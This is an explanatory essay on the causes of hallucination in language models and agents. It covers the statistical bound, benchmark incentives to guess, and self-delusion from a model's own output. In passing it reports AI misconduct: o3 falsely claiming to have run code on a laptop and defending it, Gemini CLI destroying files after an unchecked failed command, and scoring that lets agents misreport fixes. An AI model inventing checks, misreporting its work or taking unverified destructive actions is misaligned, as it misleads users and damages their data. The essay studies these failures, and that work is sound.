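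The central step of the proof considers a fact that is absent from the training data and independent of everything in it. The trained model would be the same whatever the fact turned out to be, so one can imagine drawing the correct answer after training has finished. No classifier can do better than chance on such a fact, so err_IIV is one half for the missing facts, and doubling it gives their full share. Changing the model's architecture or removing errors from the data would not help.

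The theorem also implies that some well-known hallucinations have a different cause. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all posts about people's lunches describe something mentioned nowhere else. If so, about half of a calibrated model's claims about lunches should be false. The titles of books and articles, by contrast, appear on authors' CVs, on institutional web pages and in several indexes, so few should be missing from a large training set. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why models invent references. Kalai and Vempala think the cause may be limited capacity, since a model has to store a great deal besides titles.

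Unlike the theorem, the general inequality also covers facts that have a pattern, if the model fits that pattern poorly. For example, in ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that there were two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Kalai and colleagues point out that tokens such as "EEP" make letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason in steps, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

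### How a spread of odds becomes a flat statement

Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. DeepSeek-V3 has been through post-training, so the example illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

A base model might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which would be a perfectly calibrated expression of ignorance. But to generate text, it has to choose one date, and the resulting sentence has the same form as one about Einstein's birthday, which the model has seen many times. The sentence doesn't include the probabilities. A researcher can estimate them by asking the same question 50 times, as Nakkiran and colleagues did, but someone using an agent usually sees a single answer.

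A model could state its odds when it gives a birthday, but it learns the phrasing from people who mostly knew the birthdays they were writing about. Kalai and colleagues remark that "I'm 1/365 certain" would be unnatural. Examples of "I don't know" in the training data do not solve the problem either, because they reflect gaps in the writers' knowledge, which are unrelated to the gaps in the model's. If writers say it in 2% of cases, the calibrated model in the theorem says it in 2% of cases about people it has never read about, and picks a random date in the other 98%.

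Kalai and colleagues reject word-by-word generation as the basic cause of hallucination, because any probability distribution over whole documents can be rewritten as a series of next-word probabilities. A model that composed entire documents at once would therefore be subject to the same statistics. Writing one word at a time can still leave a model with no good way to continue, for example after "Adam Kalai was born on" when it has not learned the date. Kalai and Vempala allow that word-by-word generation may cause extra errors in practice, because a model has limited computing power for planning ahead.

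### Experiments that vary the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on lists of film facts such as actor, director and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The slope is below one, which is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

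They then fine-tuned four small neural models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies. Training data with fewer singletons (facts that appear only once) again led to fewer hallucinations. This supports the theory but does not show that the mechanism in the proof caused the drop. With fewer singletons, the models also train on each fact more often, and better memorization alone could reduce errors.

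A second intervention comes closer to testing the effect of calibration. Miao and Kearns left the singleton rate unchanged and, at the end of training, trained the smaller T5 model ten extra times on 5% of the examples. This made the model overconfident about those examples, and its hallucination rate fell by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level, although ordinary training would have kept improving it. The result agrees with the prediction that a model can make fewer errors if it is less well calibrated. Miao and Kearns warn that such a model may mention the repeated facts too often.

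In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current language models, repeating examples at the end increased hallucination, while repeating them at the start reduced it by only 8–10%. The theory does not explain why the timing mattered. These models are tiny by current standards and the facts are artificial, so the experiments are stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

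### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala reject the conclusion that language models will always hallucinate, which several papers and news articles have drawn and which the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* suggests. They expect post-training to reduce hallucination at some cost to calibration. Kalai and colleagues likewise limit the claim to base models, and they describe a system that would never hallucinate. It would answer a fixed set of questions (such as the chemical symbol for gold) from a database, do sums with a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would be badly calibrated as a model of text, as the inequality requires.

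The counterexample is correct, but it sets a low standard because the system can answer hardly anything. Several papers from 2026 address the more useful question of how much a system can say without making errors.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model can avoid errors just by being uncalibrated. They define the innovation rate as the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. Like Kalai and Vempala, they assume that true statements are rare and that nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. If there are at least 10,000 unseen statements for every true one, their result implies, with 99% probability, that at least 99% of the model's innovation consists of falsehoods, whether or not the model is calibrated. A model that spreads its probability widely puts most of it on falsehoods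 because there are so many of them. If it concentrates on a few statements instead, it has no basis for picking true ones, which is why always answering "7 March" was no better than guessing at random.

On these assumptions, a larger training set cannot make a model's new statements reliable, although it may reduce how many of its statements are new. Only a model that never makes new statements can avoid hallucination completely. That conclusion depends heavily on treating all unseen statements alike. When the shop's agent works out from two dates that an order shipped "yesterday", its sentence may well be new, but a rule makes it true. The calculator in the counterexample is safe for the same reason. Das and Srivastava also define a fact as anything the source of the training data might produce, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia would never contain counts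 as a hallucination.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption because it leaves almost no probability for unseen truths, which makes scientific discovery practically impossible. The paper adds a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but don't settle. If each frontier statement has a 50% chance of being true, a model that proposes them can expect one discovery per hallucination. At 20%, it can expect one discovery for every four hallucinations. In experiments on chemical formulas and DNA sequences, models trained on data with more singletons made more discoveries, so singletons have a benefit as well as a drawback. A developer who stopped a model from saying anything new would also lose its correct conjectures.

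A separate line of theory studies whether an algorithm can learn to stop making errors. In this setting, an opponent picks a language, meaning an infinite set of strings, from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the algorithm must produce an unrevealed string from the same language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that some algorithm makes only finitely many errors if the collection is countable, meaning that its languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For every error rate above zero, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, constructed a larger collection on which an algorithm can achieve that rate but no lower one. These results do not set a minimum error rate for real models, because the languages that computer programs can define are countable and the earlier result therefore applies to them.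 That result does not limit how long the errors may continue.

Abstention also has limits. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, considers programs that may answer yes, no or "abstain". A program that always abstains is never wrong, so he asks which questions a program can answer if it must never be wrong. For any consistent formal theory that includes basic arithmetic, no program can answer yes to every statement the theory can prove and no to every statement it can disprove, even if the program may abstain on every statement the theory leaves undecided. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a related theorem by Bastounis, which states that even an idealised system that reasons consistently must hallucinate infinitely often if it cannot say "I don't know".

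These are worst-case results in logic, and Imamura notes that his does not estimate how often real systems hallucinate. Under his result, an agent can still be right about every parcel in a finite database. Together, the theorems show that a system can always avoid errors by saying less, and that in some domains it has to say less. They do not explain why post-trained models still guess when they could abstain. Kalai and colleagues attribute that to tests that give no credit for "I don't know", which is a separate explanation from the statistical one.

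### From a rare birthday to an unread file

Suppose a programmer asks an agent which port a server uses (the number other programs need to connect to it). The setting is in a file on the programmer's computer. The agent has a tool for reading files but answers "8080" without using it. The missing setting is like a missing birthday, but only part of the theory applies to it.

One step of the proof shows that if the setting is independent of everything in the training data and the transcript, no training method can make a guess about it better than chance. Real settings are less random. Port 8080 is a common choice, for example, so a guess of 8080 may often be right.

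The theorem does not show that the agent will guess. It applies to a calibrated model whose test prompts come from the same distribution as its training text. That text usually states the answer, so the model states answers about equally often, even when it has to guess. The agent meets neither condition, because it has been through post-training and the programmer's question is not a random draw from the pretraining data. The habit plausibly carries over anyway. People who name a port in a manual or a forum post have usually looked it up, so a model that imitates them will name one too, whether or not it has looked. But this is only an analogy, and nobody can use a training set's singleton rate to calculate how often agents will invent the contents of files.

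The two cases also differ in that the transcript shows whether the agent has read the file. A program could therefore mark "8080" as unsupported without knowing the correct port number, even if that number is arbitrary. Since E can be any set of errors, we can define it as the set of unsupported claims. If a model could learn to recognise these from the transcript, err_IIV could be close to zero, and the inequality would no longer require any errors.

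Kalai and Vempala similarly see "no clear statistical argument" that models summarising or translating a given document must add things it does not contain, since one can compare the output with the source and discard the mistakes. The same holds for an agent that misreports a file after opening it. The statistical explanation can account for why the agent has no reliable port number in its stored knowledge and why it fluently asserts an invented one, but not for why it didn't open the file.

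### Predictions that set this explanation apart

If the statistical explanation is right, base models should hallucinate before any training that rewards guessing, and even in the first sentence they write, before they have any output of their own to build on. They should also hallucinate more often about kinds of facts with a higher singleton rate. Researchers could test this by planting invented facts of several kinds in a pretraining corpus, varying the share of singletons between kinds, and then questioning the base model. Rewards for guessing might produce a similar pattern, since models are least sure of rare facts, but only after training with those rewards. If a base model's errors were unrelated to the singleton rate, that would be evidence against the statistical explanation but not against the other two.

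The statistical explanation also predicts how answers should vary. When a base model lacks a fact, repeated samples should vary among the plausible answers, and the most common answer's chance of being right should be about equal to its share of the samples. The results of Nakkiran and colleagues fit this prediction for short answers. Neither of the other explanations gives a reason to expect such a match.

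The theory's clearest prediction for agents is that when a tool supplies a missing fact, errors caused by not having learned that fact should disappear, however rare it was in training. The theory does not explain errors that remain when the transcript itself shows that the fact is missing, such as Qwen's answer about Lucas in Bronder's experiment.

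## The incentive explanation: tests and training reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" wherever pretraining left a gap in its knowledge. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess for the same reason students do on hard exams, where a blank answer earns no marks but a guess might earn one. Most tests of language models are marked the same way, and developers build and choose models partly by their scores on those tests.

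### Why the best guess beats a blank

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". The model is unsure which answer is right, so it has a probability for each. The proof that it should never abstain takes three steps:

1. There are finitely many possible answers and at least one is right, so their probabilities of being right add up to at least 1.
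2. At least one answer therefore has a probability q above zero.
3. Giving that answer earns q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q points on average, and abstaining earns exactly 0.

A model with no information about a birthday can expect 1/365 of a point from naming any date, which is still more than nothing.

The proof describes a test-taker that maximises its score. Reinforcement learning with the same scoring would push a model towards doing the same. If a model makes eight attempts at a question and one names the right year by luck, training strengthens that attempt but not one that said "I don't know". If none of the eight is right, they all earn the same reward, and training does not favour guessing over abstaining. The pressure to guess should therefore be greatest on questions where guesses sometimes succeed. Kalai and colleagues emphasise a less direct route, in which developers use test scores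 to choose data, architectures and algorithms. They did not train models under different scoring rules, so their work does not measure how strong either effect is.

Kalai and colleagues gave two small OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in a test called SimpleQA. The results show how the worse guesser can score higher on accuracy.

| Result on SimpleQA | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
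| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. If each error subtracted a point, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per hundred questions and o4-mini −56.2. When the prompt asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything, and its accuracy was slightly higher than o4-mini's, at 21.8% to 20.2%. Its share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, so it had been reasonable for the model to withhold them.

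GPT-5-mini also counts against a strong version of the incentive explanation. Its developer released it even though it abstained on most of these questions and the usual tests gave no credit for abstaining.

### Ten benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten tests used by four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 to see how common this marking scheme is. Nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. A reply that does not help the user should get 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations should get 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may score below a made-up answer.

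One of the nine, SWE-bench, is a test for agents. It has 2,294 software problems from GitHub, and a solution counts if the changed code passes automated tests. An agent that reports that it could not find the fault scores zero, the same as one that submits a useless change. What the agent says about its work doesn't affect the score, so it loses no points for falsely reporting that it fixed the fault.

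Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few more hallucination tests would help, so they want the main leaderboards to change their scoring. A single test can stop a model from starting too many replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word hardly affects its other scores. Abstaining, however, lowers its score on nearly every other test.

The survey covers public tests, which may differ from the rewards developers use in training. It is more than a year old, and some scoring has changed since. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists the nine tests in the firm's general index of model ability, including AA-Omniscience, whose main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The firm's version of a legal agent benchmark now gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. An agent that declines the whole task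 still gets no credit, but one that leaves out a doubtful claim can now do better than one that invents it.

### Confidence targets

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to add a rule to each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, while a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

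p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The 2025 preprint prints 2, which does not match its own formula and would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds.)

| Chance of being right | t = 0, no penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
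| 0.8 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| 0.95 | +0.95 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.5 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and several national exams in India and earlier versions of the American SAT have used them. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question and having established tests adopt this practice. If the penalty is hidden, a bold model does better when it is small and a cautious one does better when it is large, so developers will disagree about the right penalty. If the question states the penalty, one model can do well at every setting by adjusting how often it answers. Testers can then check the model's confidence without asking it for a number. At t = 0.9, for example, at least 90% of the answers it gives should be right.

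The 2026 journal version tests this proposal on four models from 2025, under the name "open rubric". Kalai and colleagues first applied a simple safeguard without stating any rule. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. The error rates below follow from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

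| Model | Right, without and with the safeguard | Wrong, without and with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. With a stated penalty of one point, the safeguard raised every model's score. Stating the penalty also helped without the safeguard, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18.

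Kalai and colleagues report that the safeguard also performs best under an open rubric with no penalty, but for that case they replaced it with a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains. The result shows that a system can follow whichever rule the question states, though it does not establish that a system can abstain without lowering its score when only accuracy counts.

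### GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contains older evidence that post-training damages calibration. Its histograms, reprinted by Kalai et al., compare the probability that the model gave to an option (A, B, C or D) on multiple-choice questions with how often that option was right. The two matched well before reinforcement learning and noticeably less well afterwards. Nakkiran et al. and Terranova et al. later found similar declines in many newer models.

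These histograms are weak evidence about guessing in particular. GPT-4's reinforcement learning relied heavily on human preferences between responses, which is a different reward from marking answers right or wrong. Any training that stops minimising cross-entropy can disturb calibration, whatever it rewards. The questions also gave the model no way to abstain.

### How often current models guess

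Current models differ widely in how they respond when they lack an answer. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, introduced a test of factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The firm shares the view that scoring without penalties for wrong answers rewards models and their developers for attempting every question (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

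The test's "hallucination rate" leaves out the questions a model got right. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, the rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

All the questions have answers, so the rate covers the questions a given model failed to answer correctly, which differ from model to model.

| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate, October–November 2026 |
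|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |

The GPT-6.2 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the Chinese business site Huxiu reports the 11% figure for Carbon in *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026).

This spread is good evidence that statistical necessity does not fix the rate in finished models. Every large model has gaps in its stored knowledge, yet Gemini 4 Argon gives a wrong answer in only 4% of the cases where it fails to give a right one. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91% for that earlier Google model in December 2025. The comparison is rough, because Flash belongs to a different class of model and the test has since dropped questions that had become too easy. Dropping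 them should have had little effect, though, because most models got them right and the rate excludes right answers. A change in the training text seems unlikely to have caused so large a fall. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of Argon's gain on the firm's general index to fewer hallucinations, so guessing less raised Argon's score on that index, at least.

The spread does not show that rewards for guessing caused the high rates. Carbon's rate nearly triples from medium to high effort with the same model, so part of the variation comes from how the model is run. Models may also differ in how well they can predict whether their answers are correct. A developer can also train a model to abstain through supervised fine-tuning on examples of abstention, without changing any reward.

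The hallucination rate can also be misleading. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, it answers about 12% of questions wrongly and leaves about 9% without a full answer. Its hallucination rate is then 12/21, or roughly 57%, almost as high as Astra's, even though about 87% of the answers it gives are right. A model that sensibly answers whenever it is 80% confident will be wrong a fifth of the time, and all those errors count towards the rate.

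The small model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of only 8%. If it knew the answers to 100 of 1,000 questions, it would answer 72 of the other 900 wrongly, and 42% of its 172 answers would be wrong, compared with about 13% for Fable. A model can easily reach a low rate by declining nearly every question, so the rate is a poor guide to how far to trust the answers it does give.

Other tests give quite different figures. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% when it announced GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, then changed it to 2% within hours. These figures cannot be compared with the 59% without the same questions and the same denominator.

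### Users, thresholds and empty searches

Developers may have reasons to reward guessing besides leaderboards. Many users probably prefer a likely answer to a refusal, and sometimes they are right to. Kalai and colleagues note that a wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, but a wrong figure for a lift's maximum load could be dangerous. Artificial Analysis makes a similar exception for programming, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful. If customers choose the model that answers more often, its developer has an incentive to keep it guessing, and new scoring rules for public tests would not remove that incentive. Incentives would still explain the guessing, but the proposed remedy would be much weaker.

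Confidence targets also assume that a model can judge how likely its answers are to be correct. In the SimpleQA experiment, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose in all but one case, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A rule to answer only above 75% confidence cannot help much if the model has high confidence in answers that are right half the time. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a threshold, and a model that behaves well under a stated rule may still bluff without one.

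Search tools reduce the number of questions a model has to guess on, but the proof also applies to models with search. Suppose an agent has to find the year a small company was founded, and twenty searches return nothing useful. Answering "I could not find it" scores 0, while giving a plausible year might score 1.

When a tool works, however, the same marking scheme favours using it. In the earlier server-setting example, 8080 might be right fairly often, but opening the file would give the right port almost every time, so an agent trying only to maximise its score would open it. Bronder's results raise the same problem. Fetching the missing value made Qwen's answers more accurate, so marking by accuracy would have favoured the check that Qwen skipped. To explain such cases, the incentive account needs a further assumption, such as a reward for short runs or a limit on tool calls. It works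 better for an agent whose search has found nothing.

### What should change when the scoring changes

Base models make things up before anyone has graded their answers, so incentives can only explain why guessing persists or grows in post-training. The clearest test would train two copies of one base model on the same questions, with the same reward for right answers, but penalize wrong answers in only one copy. If incentives matter, the copy without penalties should guess more, even in the first sentence of its reply. The singleton rate and the amount of its own text that each copy reads would be the same, so the other two explanations give no reason to expect a gap.

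Guessing should also depend on how often a guess is correct. Right-or-wrong rewards reinforce lucky guesses, which are common for a founding year or a standard port number but almost unknown for a twelve-digit tracking number. Training of this kind should therefore increase guessing more for years and port numbers than for tracking numbers, unless the habit spreads to all questions. A base model that merely imitates confident text might invent any of them.

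For agents, searches that find nothing are the decisive test of the incentive explanation. If graders gave credit for "not found" when the answer is unavailable, agents trained this way should report failed searches more often, even with the same tools and stored knowledge. If they kept inventing answers at the old rate, something other than rewards for guessing would be sustaining the behavior.

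## The self-evidence explanation: models treat their own output as information

When an agent writes that a server uses port 8080, that sentence becomes part of the input for everything the model writes afterwards. If the agent never checked the port, the sentence adds no information about it. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argue that a model trained to predict sequences will treat the sentence as information anyway. They call the resulting errors self-delusions. The term refers to a mistake in calculating probabilities, so it applies whether or not models have beliefs. The argument predates today's agents but applies to them because they also continue a sequence that contains their own output.

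### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues explain the mistake with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Researchers train a model on records of many rounds. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

The model predicts the expert well. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 50%. Once the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is.

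When the model chooses instead, it picks a box at random, say box 1, and then predicts the contents as it did for the expert's choice. It again assigns probability 1 to a prize, but the true chance is one half.

Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that is opened. If the model conditions on its own choice, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is there and when it isn't. They are wrong for the model, which picks box 1 half the time wherever the prize is. With the right numbers,

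P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½.

The "do" marks an intervention, meaning that something other than the usual cause set the value of a. Only the second calculation is right, because the prize's location influenced the expert's choice but not the model's. Similarly, neighbours have reason to expect rain when a weather forecaster leaves home with an umbrella, but not when someone grabs an umbrella at random.

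Suppose the model opens box 1 and finds the frog. The second method then correctly gives box 2 as the prize's location. An expert who always finds the prize never finds a frog, so the first method gives 0/0, and the records don't determine what the model should predict next.

### Why poor results may not correct the mistake

Ortega and colleagues use a game with five levers to show that a few bad outcomes may not correct the model. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert in this game is less reliable, and pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

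Suppose lever 1 is the best, but the model happens to pull lever 3 first and wins nothing. If it conditions on its own pull, the probability that lever 3 is the best becomes

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 1/3.

It was 1/5 before the pull, so it has risen even though the lever has just failed to pay. If the model treats the pull as an intervention, the 0.6 and the 0.1 drop out, and the probability falls to

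0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 1/13.

Each failure divides the odds of lever 3 against any other lever by three, but the model treats its own pull as evidence that multiplies those odds by six. Every failed pull therefore doubles the odds in favour of the wrong lever.

Ortega and colleagues simulated three twenty-round games with each method. When the model conditioned on its own pulls, it settled on a wrong lever in two of the three games. In one of them, it pulled lever 3 in 19 rounds and won only five times. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more levers at first and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of each game. These six games are only an illustration, and the arithmetic does not depend on them.

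### From boxes to files

For language models, θ stands for whatever people knew but did not write down when they produced the training text, such as the contents of a file someone read before posting about port 8080 on a forum. A model that imitates such posts writes as if it had read the file. It also learns that the text after a stated port number nearly always treats that number as correct.

Treating its own output as information misleads an agent that has written "8080" as a port number without checking. The most natural continuation is now one in which the port is 8080, so the agent may use that number in a connection command and later claim to have confirmed it.

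Ortega and colleagues express this as a formula for the next word. Each earlier word that the model did not generate should change the estimate of θ according to how likely a writer who knew θ would be to choose it. Words the model generated should not change the estimate in this way, because the model did not know θ. Ordinary next-word prediction uses both kinds of words as evidence about θ.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives a similar example of a stock trader who buys on private information. In the trading records, a purchase is a sign that the price will rise. A model trained on these records, but not on the private information, will make its own purchases and predict that they will be profitable, even though its purchases are not evidence that the price will rise.

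This explanation mainly concerns what happens after a model makes an unsupported claim. It applies whether the first "8080" came from imitating informed writers or from training that rewarded guessing.

### A laptop that did not exist

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a report on tests of an OpenAI model. In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop, though it had neither a laptop nor a tool for running code in these conversations. When challenged, it often defended the claim.

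The self-evidence explanation fits this behaviour well. People who write "I ran this on my laptop" usually have a laptop and have run the code. Once that sentence is in the transcript, the most fitting answer to a question about the computer is one such a person would give, perhaps including the laptop's model name and an account of what went wrong.

Transluce pointed out that OpenAI's reasoning models do not receive their private reasoning from earlier turns, which could make this worse. If a user asks how o3 arrived at a number, o3 has only its earlier answer to go on. Like any other reader, it would then have reason to infer from "I ran this" that someone ran it.

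But training that rewards pleasing answers could also have produced these transcripts. A grader who sees only the conversation can't tell whether any code ran, and may give higher marks to an answer that reports a check. The grader may also prefer a confident explanation to an admission that the check never happened. Training on such marks would teach a model to invent checks and defend them, even if it didn't treat its own earlier words as evidence.

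Some of o3's other false claims are harder to explain as attempts to please. Users reported that it described spending an afternoon or a weekend reading something when it had answered in about a minute. Few users would prefer the longer time, so this looks more like imitation of a human researcher. But a grader that generally favours signs of effort could also have encouraged these claims, and either cause could have produced the same transcripts.

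### A failed directory command

An agent can also go wrong by assuming that its own action worked. In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta published an account of a session with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), he asked it to rename a directory and move the contents into a new one. The command to create the new directory failed, but the agent went on to move the files as if the directory existed.

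On Windows, moving a file to a directory that doesn't exist can rename the file instead. Each file received the same new name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last was left. According to Gupta's analysis, the agent never checked whether the directory existed, which it could have done by listing the folder's contents.

If the failed command returned nothing, the agent's only evidence that the directory existed was its own attempt to create it. In a record of a person's session, such an attempt would be fairly good evidence, since people who go on to move files into a new directory have usually seen that it exists. If the command returned an error message, however, the agent misread a tool return, which is a different mistake. In an apology copied into a discussion on frontpage, the agent wrote that the command "likely failed silently", which supports the first version. But it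 wrote this after the damage was done, and a model can generate a plausible explanation of its mistake without access to the cause.

### When self-delusion should fade

Ortega and colleagues limit their claim to models that cannot see θ. When a model can see θ, conditioning and intervening give the same answer. A model that has looked inside the boxes learns nothing more from its own choice, and an agent that has read the file does not need to infer the port from its own sentence. They also expect the effect to be small when observations reveal most of what the expert knew. Self-delusion should therefore be worst where tools return little or nothing.

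In Bronder's experiment, Qwen withdrew its unsupported claims only when a tool return contradicted them. This result is consistent with the self-evidence explanation, but an agent that had no reason to reconsider would also behave this way.

Training can also reduce the problem, but Ortega and colleagues show that recordings of experts are not enough in general. Suppose the recorded expert opened box 2 and the model, during training, picks box 1. The recording doesn't show what happens after box 1 is opened. Another recording that begins with box 1 won't help, because the prize was probably in a different box in that round than in this one. In their solution, an expert follows the model's own run and shows at each step what they would have done, while the model's choice stays in the history. The model then learns what an informed person would do after an uninformed choice.

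Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning mostly train a model on existing text, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts. An agent that states a port number without checking it, fails to connect and loses reward can learn that stating a number does not replace reading the file. This works only if the reward depends on whether the claim was true, which it does not under scoring like SWE-bench's.

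*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models have a "blind spot" for errors in their own output and traces it partly to training on human demonstrations and preferences. These favour polished, error-free answers, so models see few examples of someone noticing an error and correcting it. Models trained by reinforcement learning against known correct answers used more phrases that signal a correction, as one would expect if learning from their own attempts helps.

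### Changing who appears to have made a claim

Unlike the model with the boxes, chat models have labels that mark which parts of the transcript are their own. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether these labels matter by keeping a wrong claim identical, character for character, and changing only its apparent source.

They inserted an error, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning as one of its own thoughts. They kept only problems on which the model continued for two turns without pointing out the error, then asked it to check its reasoning. In some runs the error appeared only among the model's thoughts, and in others the researchers added a copy as a user message, a calculator result or an entry in the system's memory. A second model judged whether the reply explicitly rejected the error. Each row of the table is based on 30 problems.

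| Model and task | Own thought only | Copy from user | Copy from tool | Copy in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

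Chen and colleagues found that at least one change of source significantly increased explicit correction in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task they tested. One of the two exceptions involved gpt-oss-20B, which already corrected most errors. Repetition does not explain the increase, because putting the second copy among Qwen's own thoughts raised the rate only from 17% to 23%. Warning Qwen that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3%.

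These results rule out the simplest version of the self-evidence explanation, in which a model treats all text alike. The models were more likely to doubt other people's claims than their own. They should have done the opposite, because a claim from a user or a tool might add new information, while a model's own claim can't contain more than the information it was based on.

In a separate test, Chen and colleagues planted wrong claims in problems that the models had previously solved. Qwen adopted the claim in its final answer about 83% of the time when it appeared as Qwen's own thought, and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside. This strongly supports the idea that models rely too much on their own output. But Qwen's resistance to outside claims was fragile, since one sentence telling it to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised adoption from 3.3% to 70%.

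The final answers in the main experiment, however, indicate that in most cases the models recalculated without saying so and left the wrong step uncorrected. When the claim appeared only in its own thoughts, Qwen explicitly rejected it in 17% of cases but still reached the right answer in 77%. Llama never rejected it on arithmetic problems and was right in 70%. Changing the claim's source did not significantly change either model's final accuracy.

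Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could check the claim but had not learned to single out one of their own thoughts and reject it. Training gives them much more practice in replying to users and tools than in replying to themselves. On this view, a model can fail to correct its own claim without treating it as evidence. The 83% figure is hard to explain this way, but it comes from one model on one kind of problem, and the two experiments selected their problems differently.

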